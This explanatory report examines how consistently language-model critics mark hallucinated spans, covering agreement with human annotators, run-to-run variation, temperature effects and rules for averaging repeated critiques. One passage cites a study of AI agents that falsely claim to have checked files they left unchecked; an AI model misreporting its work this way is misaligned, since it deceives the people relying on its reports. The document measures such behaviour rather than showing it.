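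| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.8% | 67.7% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 29.5% | 32.4% |

GPT-5 found most of the hallucinated text, but more than two-thirds of the text it flagged had not been marked by human annotators. The older o3 had a higher F1 because it flagged less correct text. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, had low precision and missed most of the hallucinations.

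Some of the apparent false flags may be real errors, since the later reannotation of RAGTruth added many spans. Even so, GPT-5's labels agree poorly with human labels on this task, whereas TokenHD uses them as part of its reference for mathematics. The tasks probably explain part of this difference, because a reader can check whether 12 × 7 equals 74 but often has to use judgement to decide whether a paraphrase goes beyond its source.

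Kasner and colleagues found that models differed widely in how often they falsely flagged errors in translations. Professional translators had left 66.0% of the texts unmarked, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, left only 7.0% and 6.2% unmarked. The reasoning models o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both from January 2025, left more unmarked, at 35.8% and 50.0%.

Whether single critiques mostly miss errors or mostly flag too much therefore depends on the critic and the task. A figure measured on mathematics is weak evidence of how the same critic will treat a summary.

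### How well human annotators agree

A critic's F1 against human marks is harder to interpret because human annotators often disagree with one another. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) used a dataset from a 2023 shared task with three independent rounds of human annotation, marking errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. They compared the rounds in pairs, and compared each round with the marks from four models.

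| Measure (F1) | Between human rounds | Between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Spans that share at least one character | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Overlap in characters | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

Human agreement reached only 0.51, even when two marked spans counted as a match if they shared a single character. Translation errors include awkward phrasing and punctuation, so people may agree more often about plain factual hallucinations. The models came closest to human agreement on major errors and did much worse on minor ones.

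The gap was wider on a newer dataset, from 2025, where human agreement on overlapping spans was 0.45, against 0.30 or 0.31 for the models. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1, all from 2025, and Qwen3.5-397B, from 2026. Almaghout and colleagues turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for GPT-OSS. Given how much reasoning helped on SHAM-Bench, these results may understate what the models can do.

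Kasner and colleagues found similarly low agreement on texts written from structured data. When they marked the same 12 texts themselves, their agreement averaged an F1 of 0.444, counting only spans with the same error category. o3-mini scored 0.330 and GPT-4o scored 0.206 against crowdworkers' marks on a larger set.

Kasner and colleagues also tested models on marking propaganda techniques in news articles, a span-marking task unrelated to hallucination. Scores were lower still, at most 0.136, partly because annotators had to choose among 18 categories. Ignoring the category raised the best score to 0.343.

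Low agreement with human marks can result from errors in those marks, because an evaluation that treats them as the truth penalises a critic for disagreeing with bad annotations. Kasner and colleagues examined 108 of the models' annotations of the texts written from data and judged 52 completely correct. Of 108 annotations by crowdworkers, they judged 49 completely correct, even though these crowdworkers had passed a qualification test that about four in five candidates failed.

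### When a critic is wrong

A critic can score higher against human annotators than they score against each other, so human agreement isn't a strict ceiling on a critic's score, though it is sometimes described as one. Suppose an answer contains ten wrong words. Two annotators each mark seven of them, with five in common, and neither marks any correct words. The F1 between the annotators is 5/7, or about 0.71. A perfect critic would flag all ten. Compared with either annotator, it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.7, which gives an F1 of about 0.82.

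The perfect critic scores higher than the annotators do against each other, but still well below 1. The three flags counted as false are errors that the annotator missed. If annotators share a misconception, they can agree closely with each other while a critic that is right scores low.

A critic that scores 0.44 on the 2023 translations is fairly close to the human score of 0.51, which measures how well one annotator agrees with another. Not all of the gap between 0.44 and 1 can therefore be counted as the critic's error. GPT-5-mini's 0.498 on SHAM-Bench doesn't show that it has reached human level, because the tasks and measures are different and Huang and Lane report no human agreement for the same answers.

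When annotators disagree strongly with each other, a critic's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that the critic is wrong. Almaghout and colleagues found that two rounds of human quality scores for translations from English into Hindi and Thai agreed no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which the researchers took as a sign that one of the human rounds had problems.

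A mismatch between a model and the annotators is much more informative when the annotators agree with each other. The 2025 dataset included translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators and models had the same instruction to give a translation in the wrong language variety a score of zero. The annotators did so consistently, with agreement above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate.

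## How much critiques of the same answer differ between runs

Run-to-run variation is the difference between critiques of the same answer when the prompt, model and settings also stay the same. A critic with an F1 of 0.5 might make the same mistakes in every run, or different ones each time. Averaging repeated critiques can help only if the mistakes vary, because it can't remove a mistake that appears in every critique.

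### What changes between runs

Suppose a critic reads the Aldport summary four times and also rates how serious each error is.

| Run | Quote | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "runs on electric light" | Minor |
| 2 | None ("No errors!") | None |
| 3 | "on electric light and went automatic" | Minor |
| 4 | "runs on electric light" | Major |

In run 2 the critic misses the error, so four words that had a 1 in run 1 now have a 0. In run 3 it finds the error but moves both ends of the quote, which drops one word and adds three. In run 4 only the severity changes, so the token labels stay the same. Severity would affect the labels if the prompt asked only for major errors, because the critic would report the lamp in only some runs.

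A token's flag rate is the probability that a critic flags it in one run. If the flag rate is *p*, two independent runs disagree about the token with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That probability is zero for a token that the critic always or never flags, 18% at a flag rate of 0.9, and 50% at a flag rate of 0.5.

Like plain accuracy, agreement over all tokens can be misleadingly high. If two critiques of a 500-token solution each quote a different ten-token passage, they agree on 96% of the tokens but have no flagged token in common. The F1 between the two critiques is zero, which better reflects their disagreement about what to flag.

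Converting quotes into labels can also add some variation. Min and colleagues use a language model to restore misquoted passages, so two runs that produce the same faulty quote could still get different labels.

### Why the same request gives different critiques

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the program running the model then makes a weighted random choice, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score of *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

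$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a critic has a 60% chance of starting its reply with a quote and a 40% chance of starting with "No errors!". Lowering the temperature to 0.4 changes these chances to about 73% and 27%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 55% and 45%. At a temperature of 0, the program takes the most likely token.

A critic that reasons before it replies makes hundreds or thousands of these choices, and each one affects what follows. One run might start with the dates in the Aldport summary, find them correct and stop checking, while another might start with the lamp. Runs that reason differently can still produce the same labels.

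The same request can produce different text even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Rounding makes runs differ only when the order of the additions changes. Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the size of a batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this explanation, which comes from the company Thinking Machines Lab. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests are in it. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because it makes the random choices repeatable but not the rounding. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), specially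 written software can produce identical output every time, but it has drawbacks.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these small numerical differences across several models, batch sizes and types of processor. They had a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but a negligible one on those close to 0 or 1.

### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the visible variation between runs, but it also hides how often a critic would flag a word under sampling. A critic that flags a word in 55% of sampled runs and one that flags it in 99% may both flag it every time at temperature zero.

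A critique generated at temperature zero may differ from what most sampled runs would conclude. Suppose an answer includes an unsupported detail about a lamp. A critic has a 55% chance of checking the answer's dates first, and then it flags the lamp only 40% of the time. It has a 45% chance of checking the lamp first, and then it always flags it. Sampled runs would therefore flag the lamp 67% of the time (0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 1). At temperature zero, the critic takes the likelier option at each step, so it starts with the dates and misses the lamp every time.

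*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested whether turning off sampling makes judgments more accurate. Three models labeled summaries from SummaC, a benchmark with 5,212 test summaries, as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | One sampled run, average ± standard deviation | No sampling | Majority of three sampled runs |
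|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments, turning off sampling brought no improvement, whereas a majority vote over three sampled runs gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Their conclusion that turning it off hurts performance is less safe, because the losses were small and none was larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs.

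Other annotation studies found that temperature affects consistency more reliably than accuracy. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had models label distorted patterns of thinking in text. With one of its prompts, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced GPT-4o's agreement with itself from 0.63 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested three models at six temperatures from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures generally made the labels less repeatable, but accuracy did not fall consistently. At the higher settings some runs failed, mostly because the models did not produce valid JSON.

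Temperature zero is a poor setting for repeated critiques, since ten runs would mostly be copies of one another. It is still useful for reproducing a result or finding a bug.

### Ten scores for one translation

*GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) shows how much repeated judgments can differ. It has GPT-4.1-mini look for errors in a translation one segment at a time, with the full source document as context. The model gives each error a type, a severity and a short description, but does not mark a span. A program then starts at 0 and subtracts 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major error, 0.1 for each minor punctuation error and 1 for any other minor error.

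Junczys-Dowmunt set the temperature to 0.4 and scored every segment ten times. One segment was the English headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition", in which "center" is a verb. The German translation turned "water center" into a noun, "Wasserzentrum", and left out the word "exhibition". The ten runs produced four different scores for this translation.

| Runs | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors | Score |
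|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 2, 5 and 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −55 |

Every run reported two or three errors, so most of the 49-point range comes from the severity ratings. In run 1 the model rated both the mistranslation and the missing word as critical, which took 50 points off the score. Two major errors would have taken off 10. Hard labels ignore severity, so these scores may exaggerate how much a critic's token labels would have differed between runs. The error counts alone aren't enough to tell, because they don't show whether the runs reported the same errors.

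In the 2024 test sets, a segment's highest and lowest scores sometimes differed by several hundred points, and 200 points is equivalent to eight critical errors. However, this difference depends on only the two most extreme of the ten runs, so it can be large even when most runs agree. The headline received the same score in half the runs.

Junczys-Dowmunt's choice of run made almost no difference over a whole test set. For the nine single runs listed in the 2024 results, the average correlation with human scores was between 0.716 and 0.723. On the 2023 test sets, under the same scoring rules, it was between 0.747 and 0.752 for all ten runs.

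The 2024 average combines six figures, two for each of three language pairs. One measures how well the method compares whole translation systems, and the other measures how well it compares translations of individual segments.

| Language pair | Range across runs, comparing systems | Range across runs, comparing segment translations |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.808–0.836 | 0.534–0.541 |
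| English to Spanish | 0.801–0.840 | 0.685–0.688 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.904–0.924 | 0.544–0.555 |

The figures for comparing systems changed by as much as 0.039, perhaps because there are far fewer systems than segments. The segment figures barely changed, even though they depend on the same erratic scores.

Large test sets are stable because a run that is unusually harsh on one segment may be unusually lenient on another. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, and each has an independent 15% chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict. The number of unusual verdicts then has a standard deviation of

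$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 11$$

or about 1% of the total. If some of the changes are from yes to no and others from no to yes, the overall share of "yes" verdicts moves by even less.

A steady benchmark score is therefore no evidence that the individual judgments are steady. One run may be enough to compare two translation systems, but relying on one run to highlight particular words for a reader is riskier.

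Repeated runs are comparable only if the model stays the same, and users of a commercial service can't assume that it does. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 and much worse ones in May 2025. The original results could be reproduced only with an older, frozen version of the model.

### Repeated labels and preferences

Several studies measure how often a model changes a label, rating or preference. They show that consistency varies widely between tasks, but not whether the model's quoted spans would change.

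Haldar and Hockenmaier used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement between runs and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and people often treat 0.8 as the minimum for good agreement. Each of the three models ran three times at a temperature of 0.6 on the SummaC summaries and on MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a judge chooses the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie.

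| Model | Alpha for summary labels | Alpha for chatbot preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

With two labels, chance disagreement can't exceed 50%, so two runs of the same model disagreed on at most 34% of the summaries for Llama 3.1, 19% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11% for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5 for several qualities, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual consistency, but all three models were unreliable about fluency.

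Asking the models to reason step by step, giving them examples, or doing both changed the alphas for summary labels by less than 0.02. Alpha also stayed about the same in early tests with up to ten runs. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of a judge's inconsistency without making each run more consistent.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used many more repetitions on a much smaller set of questions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, meaning the share of trials that differed from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6% across both judges but varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate reached 56%. A rate above 50% was possible because the judges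 could also call a tie.

Flip rates were below 5% for knowledge questions and role play, but for coding they were 39% with GPT-4o-mini and 22% with GPT-4.1-mini. Each category had so few questions that these differences could be due to chance. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses that were hard to separate, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for responses of clearly different quality.

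Some of the flips may have come from response order rather than sampling, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two responses between trials. A judge that always picked the first response would appear to change its verdict about half the time. Order may also explain some of the flips at temperature zero, where the average flip rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes these remaining flips to computation that is not fully repeatable, but one question still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected from a judge that always picks the first response.

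Yagubyan also estimated how many trials a majority vote needs to match the verdict from all 50. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time.

| Questions | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 with average flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| The 15 with average flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

The average of 11 trials is therefore more than the easy questions need and far too few for the hard ones. Running enough trials to match the 50-trial verdict also makes the result stable but not necessarily correct, because the 50-trial verdict can itself be wrong. If the 50 trials split 26 to 24, that verdict is close to arbitrary. Yagubyan describes the non-majority verdicts as "incorrect", but the study has no human verdicts for these questions to check them against.

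In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini as a judge to classify the actions of AI agents as hallucinated, incomplete or faithful. Two runs at temperature 1 matched a run at temperature 0 in 84.9% and 81.9% of cases, and they describe the judge as stable.

Even so, between 15% and 18% of its verdicts changed, which is similar to Yagubyan's results. A flip rate measures how often trials depart from the majority verdict. Two single trials disagree more often than that, because either one can depart from the majority. A rough calculation from Yagubyan's averages for easy and hard questions suggests that two trials would disagree about 20% of the time. The two studies differ more in how they describe the variation than in how much they found. This much variation may well be acceptable for Zhang and colleagues, who mainly wanted average hallucination rates for different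 agents.

A recent model can be much more consistent on a narrower question. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether AI agents that left some files unchecked admit this, omit it or falsely claim to have checked everything. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 such cases eight times each, with the same input every time, and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the most common verdict for its case 97.7% of the time. The stronger model and the clearly defined categories could both have contributed to this consistency, and the study does not separate their effects.

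### Repeated spans

Fewer studies directly measure whether repeated runs mark the same spans. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a language model ran three times with identical settings, marking spans in AI-written stories for five African communities. The F1 between runs averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.68 for Xichangana to 0.82 for Hausa. Agreement on the category of a span was higher, averaging 88%. The task resembles a critic's because the model had to decide what to mark and where each mark should end, though the spans were not specifically hallucinations.

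The spans were far more consistent than accurate. Combining several judges' spans by majority vote gave an F1 of only 0.20 against human marks on the Hausa stories, even with credit for partial overlap. A critic can therefore mark similar spans in each run even when most of them don't match what people mark.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) shows more clearly how often a model finds an item in one run and misses it in another. A model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, and the F1 between the two runs was 78.3%. The runs shared 63 issues, which implies that about 35 others appeared in only one run. Two human experts agreed more closely, with an F1 of 88.1%. The gap was much wider for legal citations, where F1 was 73.2% between the model's runs and 97.1% between the experts. Because the task was to extract items rather than mark tokens, these results can't show how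 much span boundaries move between runs.

When the units of text are large, boundaries may vary less between runs than labels do. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) had three models each divide ancient myths into segments and label them ten times, and found that the boundaries agreed but the labels did not. However, those boundaries fell between whole lines or blocks of text. A hallucination critic can start or end a quote at any word, which leaves much more room for small differences.

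Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, ran models *K* times on each answer in RAGTruth and kept the critique with the highest F1 against human labels of hallucinated spans. With one run, reasoning first barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's average F1 (16.2% with reasoning, 16.0% without) and helped Qwen3-8B only slightly. As *K* increased, the best critique with reasoning outscored the best one without it by a growing margin. Models with 14 billion parameters behaved similarly.

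The best of *K* critiques can improve as *K* grows only if the critiques differ, so this result is evidence that the spans vary. The growing advantage of reasoning suggests that different reasoning paths lead to a wider range of quotes, including some very good ones. Su and colleagues took this as a reason to train models to produce the good critiques more often.

Averaging would not necessarily find the best critique. Su and colleagues could identify it only because they had the human labels, which a critic's user normally lacks. Suppose that, of five critiques of the Aldport summary, one quotes only the real error, "runs on electric light", two wrongly quote "It stands 30 metres tall", and two wrongly quote "went automatic in 1984". The best critique has an F1 of 1. Averaging gives the words of the real error a score of 0.2 and the wrongly quoted words 0.4, so any threshold low enough to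 flag the real error also flags the wrongly quoted words.

More runs would widen the gap between the two methods. If each critique independently has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of *K* critiques is right is 1 − 0.8<sup>*K*</sup>, which is 89% for ten runs. A majority of the ten would be right less than 1% of the time. Even random guesses would improve under best-of-*K* selection, because it uses the correct answers to pick the best guess.

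Min and colleagues repeat critiques to reduce run-to-run variation, but they report no measurement of it. Their filtering gives only indirect evidence. They removed solutions with what they call low annotation consistency, meaning that no token had a combined score of at least 0.5. A solution could fail this test even if every critique reported an error, because the critiques could quote different passages. This filter makes the training labels cleaner but removes some of the cases where the critics varied most. Calculating the F1 between pairs of critiques before filtering would show how much they varied.

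## Averaging repeated critiques into a soft score

Critiques of the same answer often differ, so it takes several runs to show how often the critic flags a word.

Suppose a source document describes a museum in Leeds that opened in 1987 and has 40 rooms. A model writes, "The museum opened in 1978, has 40 rooms and is free to enter." The year is wrong, and the source contains nothing about admission, so the hallucinated words are "1978" and "free to enter". Five runs of the same critic might produce these quotes.

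| Run | Quotes |
|---|---|
| 1 | "opened in 1978", "free to enter" |
| 2 | "1978" |
| 3 | "1978", "40 rooms" |
| 4 | "opened in 1978" |
| 5 | "1978", "free to enter" |

Every run catches the wrong year, but only two catch the admission claim. Run 3 also flags the number of rooms, which is correct.

### The averaging formula

In TokenHD, Min and colleagues convert each critique into hard labels and then average the labels for each token. If a critic produces *C* critiques, and *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*c*)</sup> is the label of token *i* in critique *c*, the soft score is

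$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_i^{(c)}$$

This gives the following scores for the museum answer. The last two columns show the label after applying a threshold of 0.5 and the label a perfect critic would give.

| Words | Labels in runs 1 to 5 | Soft score | Label at 0.5 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1978" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "opened in" | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
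| "free to enter" | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| "40 rooms" | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| All other words | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold removes the false flag on "40 rooms". It also narrows the first error to the year, since "opened in" scores below 0.5. But it drops "free to enter", a real hallucination that two of the five critiques marked.

That loss outweighs the gains when measured by F1. The final labels have perfect precision but mark only one of the four hallucinated words, so their F1 is 0.4. The five critiques have individual F1 scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.29, 0.29 and 1.00, which average 0.55. These runs are invented, so they aren't evidence about real critics, but they show that a thresholded average can have a lower F1 than the individual critiques do on average.

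### How fast the noise shrinks

Let *p* be a token's flag rate. A single label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is *p*. Since 0 and 1 are equal to their own squares, the expected value of the squared label is also *p*. The variance of one label is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = E[a^2] - E[a]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If the runs are independent, their variances add up. The sum of *C* labels has an expected value of *Cp* and a variance of *Cp*(1 − *p*). Dividing the sum by *C* divides its expected value by *C* and its variance by *C*², so

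$$E[\bar{a}] = p \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{a}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{C}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the soft score typically falls from the flag rate.

| Critiques | Standard error at a flag rate of 0.5 | Standard error at a flag rate of 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
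| 40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many critiques. At a flag rate of 0.5, going from 5 critiques to 20 reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.11, and halving it again would take 80. The first few extra critiques bring most of the benefit. Min and colleagues do not report their value of *C*, so we don't know how much noise remains in their scores.

The soft score's expected value is *p*, the rate at which the critic flags the token, however many critiques are averaged. More critiques bring the score closer to *p*, but they don't correct *p* if the critic is usually wrong about the token.

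Critiques from separate requests with sampling turned on should be close to independent. Critiques generated at temperature zero are not, and neither are those from a single conversation, where the critic can see its earlier critiques and may copy them.

The formula also scores each token separately. "Free", "to" and "enter" all score 0.4, but the critic flagged them together each time, so their scores are not three separate measurements. A long phrase's score is therefore no more certain than a short one's if the critic always quotes the phrase whole.

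The same averaging works for scores that cover a whole answer. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026), a trained model scores the same question and answer several times, and the mean is the final truthfulness score.

### What a soft score of 0.4 means

A score of 0.4 for "free to enter" means that this critic, with this prompt and these settings, flagged the phrase in two of five runs. The score estimates how often the critic would flag the phrase if the runs continued. It does not mean the phrase has a 40% chance of being hallucinated, and "opened in" has the same score even though nothing is wrong with it.

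Estimating that chance would take labeled data. Suppose people have checked 1,000 words and found 40 hallucinated ones. If 10 of the hallucinated words and 30 of the correct ones score 0.4, then a word with that score has a 25% chance of being hallucinated. This chance depends on how common hallucinations are. If 200 of the 1,000 words were hallucinated, and the critic gave 0.4 to the same share of hallucinated words and the same share of correct words as before, about 50 hallucinated words and 25 correct ones would have that score, and the chance would be 67%.

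Five runs are also too few to estimate the flag rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of flag rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Result | Soft score | 95% confidence interval for the flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 flags in 5 runs | 0.0 | 0% to 52% |
| 2 flags in 5 runs | 0.4 | 5% to 85% |
| 5 flags in 5 runs | 1.0 | 48% to 100% |
| 20 flags in 50 runs | 0.4 | 26% to 55% |

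Even a score of 0 or 1 leaves a lot of doubt. A critic that flags a word in a third of its runs has a 13% chance of missing it five times in a row. Putting such a score into the variance formula in place of *p* would give a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

### Ties and the choice of threshold

A token can score exactly 0.5 only if the number of critiques is even. If a sixth critique of the museum answer also quoted "free to enter", the phrase would score 3 out of 6. Min and colleagues count a token as hallucinated only if its score is above the threshold, so they would not flag the phrase, whereas a rule of "at least 0.5" would.

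Ties are common for tokens that a critic flags about half the time. If the probability of a flag is 0.5, the chance of an exact tie is 50% with two critiques, 38% with four and 25% with ten. With two critiques, a threshold of "above 0.5" requires both to flag the token, while "at least 0.5" requires one.

Under the "above 0.5" rule, adding a run to reach an even number can remove tokens from the flagged set but can't add any. For example, a token needs two flags from three critiques, but three flags from four. An odd number of runs avoids this problem when there is only one critic.

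When filtering their training data, Min and colleagues keep a solution whose highest combined score is exactly 0.5, even though none of its tokens would count as hallucinated. This should rarely matter in TokenHD, where the combined scores come from four critics with unequal weights and a score of exactly 0.5 is unlikely.

Small changes to the threshold often don't change the labels produced from averaged critiques. With five runs, a token can have only six scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), so thresholds of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 all produce the same labels. With ten runs, a token marked in five of them scores 0.5, which exceeds a threshold of 0.45 but not 0.5 or 0.55.

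Min and colleagues tried these three thresholds on their trained detector, which can give any score between 0 and 1. They varied the detector and reference-label thresholds separately. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, F1 changed by at most 1.66 percentage points from its value at 0.5. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, it changed by up to 3.37 points.

### Any run, most runs or every run

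A threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a majority vote on each token. Stricter and looser rules make different mistakes on the museum answer.

| Rule | Flagged words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any run | "opened in 1978", "40 rooms", "free to enter" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| At least two runs | "opened in 1978", "free to enter" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Majority | "1978" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
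| Every run | "1978" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

No threshold gets every word right, because "opened in" and "free to enter" have the same score. The low threshold does best here because the critic misses a real error in most runs. If the critic had instead falsely flagged the same words in two runs out of five, the majority rule would have done better.

The next table gives the chance that each rule flags a token after five independent runs.

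| Flag rate | Any run | Majority | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

Adding runs increases false flags under the any-run rule and missed errors under the rule that every run must agree. A correct word that the critic flags 5% of the time has a 23% chance of being flagged at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty. An error that the critic finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of being flagged in all twenty runs.

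A majority vote pushes each token towards the verdict the critic gives most often, so adding runs makes the vote more likely to miss an unsupported span that the critic flags less than half the time. If the true flag rate of "free to enter" is 0.4, a single critique finds it 40% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of eleven only 25%.

Requiring unanimity makes sense when false flags are the main problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes such a case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company uses language models to check its products' responses for failures such as false claims or excessive praise. Most of the flags were of little use to its analysts. When a second model re-examined 140,000 reported failures from a six-month period, it confirmed only 6% of them.

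The company now has 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure. An evaluator runs the same judge up to five times, one run after another, and stops as soon as one finds no failure. It reports a failure only if every run finds one. Cases with a split verdict go into a lower-priority log of "minority reports".

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. The share of flags that marked real failures rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, and false flags fell by 99%.

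The improvement can't be attributed to unanimity alone, because Rohlfs and colleagues made two other changes at the same time. They chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote many of the grading instructions so that only clear, serious failures would count. They did not test every combination of these changes, and they checked the flags with different methods before and after.

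Rohlfs and colleagues report one trial that varied only the number of runs. Increasing the runs from one to three under the unanimous rule reduced flags by about 40% on average for three evaluators. Five of the final evaluators use a single run, yet one of these, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.28% of the test cases to flagging none. The researchers conclude from their records that the new instructions were probably the main reason precision rose.

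The number of real failures found also rose, from 24 to 43. Requiring unanimity probably did not cause this increase, because if the judge and its instructions stay the same, requiring more runs to agree can remove flags but not add them.

In the three-run trial, about 60% of the flags survived the vote. Nearly all the original flags were false, so the judges probably repeated many of the same false flags in every run, and a vote among identical judges can't remove those.

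The final evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a set of severe failures. The team built that set from unmistakable examples, which a judge should flag almost every time, so the result offers little reassurance about errors like "free to enter". With a flag rate of 0.4, such an error would get five flags out of five only 1% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not test borderline cases, and they consider the unanimous rule unsuitable for front-line moderation.

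Stopping at the first pass keeps their average close to one run per case, because most cases pass immediately. A critic that marks spans would save fewer runs, because each run covers the whole answer and the runs must continue as long as any word has been flagged in all of them. In the museum example, the flags on "1978" would make all five runs necessary. Stopping early also leaves too few runs to estimate flag rates.

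### Giving the mildest runs more weight

Junczys-Dowmunt uses a compromise between the average and the mildest verdict in GEMBA-MQM V2, the translation metric that scored one headline ten times and got results from −6 to −55. The method first removes any score more than two standard deviations from the mean. It then sorts the remaining *n* scores from best to worst and weights each by the reciprocal of its rank:

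$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} s_{(r)}/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}$$

Here *s*<sub>(*r*)</sub> is the score at rank *r*. The best score gets a weight of 1, the next gets 1/2, and so on.

For the headline, the score of −55 is an outlier. Of the other nine scores, five are −6, three are −11 and one is −50.

| Score | Ranks | Total weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 to 5 | 2.283 | −13.70 |
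| −11 | 6 to 8 | 0.435 | −4.78 |
| −50 | 9 | 0.111 | −5.56 |
| Total | | 2.829 | −24.04 |

Dividing −24.04 by 2.829 gives −8.50. The plain mean of the same nine scores is −12.55.

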